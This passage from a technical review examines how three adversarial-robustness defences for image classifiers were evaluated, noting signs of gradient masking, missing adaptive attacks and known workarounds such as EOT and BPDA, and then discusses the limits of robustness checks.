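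Goyal and colleagues tested MOAT on 500 ImageNet pictures, using an attack that was not adapted to it. Dropping parts reduced one model's computation from 4.54 to 3.12 billion operations per picture. The attack raised it to 3.98 billion, and MOAT brought it back down to 3.26 billion. Clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 76.5%.

They only argue that MOAT would withstand an attacker who knows about it. Their reasons are that random resizing forces the attacker to use EOT, which takes a lot of computation, and that JPEG's rounding blocks the gradient. Both obstacles have known workarounds. EOT with ten draws over the attack's 500 steps would take 5,000 gradients per picture, about half of what Sitawarin and colleagues' attack used, and BPDA handles the rounding. Since the attack targets cost, the second check also changes to whether the cost climbs to the full 4.54, as it should with a large enough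 budget.

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, ran an adaptive attack. Their defence shifts the picture by a few pixels in every direction, computes the network's features for each copy, shifts the features back and averages them. With shifts of up to three pixels, this takes 49 copies. The experiments use a fixed list of shifts, although the defence's name suggests randomness. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

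| Attack | No shifts | With shifts, attack ignores them | With shifts, attack includes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.37% | 55.17% | 52.39% |
| Ensemble of attacks | 45.90% | 53.68% | 50.95% |
| AutoAttack | 44.11% | 49.78% | not reported |

The most important missing figure is accuracy against an AutoAttack that accounts for the shifts, because AutoAttack reduced accuracy more while ignoring them than either of the other attacks did while accounting for them. An attacker who knows about the shifts can still submit AutoAttack's existing images, so accuracy is at most 49.78%, and the gain over the undefended model is at most 5.7 points. Adapting AutoAttack to the shifts could reduce both figures further.

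A more basic problem is that the attack in their ImageNet tests was too weak to show how much the defence adds. An undefended ResNet-50 kept 15.21% accuracy at a budget of 1/255 and still had 8.51% at 8/255, where an ordinary model should be close to zero.

Lao and colleagues also present the memory an adaptive attack needs as a form of protection. With 49 copies of one ImageNet picture, memory use rose from 346 MB to 10.6 GB, which they call impractical on standard hardware. But the attacker doesn't need to hold all the copies in memory at once. Because the defence averages the copies' features, the attacker can compute the average first, find the gradient with respect to it, and then backpropagate through one copy at a time. This takes longer but needs little more memory than attacking a single copy.

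Oscillatory predictive learning has the most thorough tests of the three. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, replace ordinary neurons with small rotating vectors that pull on their neighbours, starting from random positions. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another. It has 86.81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and these results at 8/255:

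| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack, random version, 20 draws | 76.63% |
| Transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues point out that Square Attack lowers accuracy less than AutoAttack, as it should, and that the reverse would be a classic sign of gradient masking. But such a reversal appears in their last row, where an attacker who had never seen the model lowered accuracy by six points more than one who had its weights. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy further, yet their abstract still leads with 76.63%.

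That figure is also the basis for a claimed 5.34-point lead over DiffPure's 71.29%. The transfer attack alone eliminates the lead, and DiffPure's 71.29% was measured before attacks with exact gradients reduced it to around 46%.

Habibi and colleagues report no test with larger budgets or rescaled logits. Their robustness figure also calls for caution because giving each rotating vector four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92% but cut robust accuracy to nearly zero. They suggest that two dimensions keep the vectors too tightly coupled for an attack to exploit, but they haven't tested this. The two-dimensional version might instead only be harder to attack by gradient. Testing it on adversarial examples made against the four-dimensional version would help to decide between these explanations, because that version should be a much closer substitute than a ResNet-50.

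The other result is in their table of settings, where two training runs with identical listed settings have robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, robustness varies far more between runs than the 0.76-point spread they report for the main result.

The table also includes a version without randomness, at 76.81%. If that figure is correct, randomness isn't the source of the robustness. This version is also easier to test, because the full standard AutoAttack works on it without averaging.

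### What the checks cannot show

A defence can pass all six checks and still be weak. Athalye and colleagues warn that their symptoms may not cover every case of masking. Most of the checks compare one attack with another, so they reveal a problem only if at least one attack works. If every attack fails in the same way, the results will look consistent.

Random sampling is unlikely to find rare mistakes. If one in a billion allowed images fools the model, 100,000 random samples have a 0.01% chance of including one. A gradient attack could still find one, but only if the gradient leads to it. The test with a known answer is also limited, because an attack may solve the constructed problem and fail on the real one.

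The burden of proof is also unequal, because an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does. Experiments can't show that, but evidence from them can accumulate, and years of failed attacks by outsiders are better evidence than any set of tests run by a defence's own developers. For example, Athalye and colleagues found no gradient masking in adversarial training in 2018, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still counts it among the defences that withstand adaptive attacks.

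A robustness figure applies only to the kind of change that the attackers tried. A model trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations has only limited robustness to perturbations measured by other distances, so 50% robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't predict its accuracy when an attacker changes a few pixels by a large amount.
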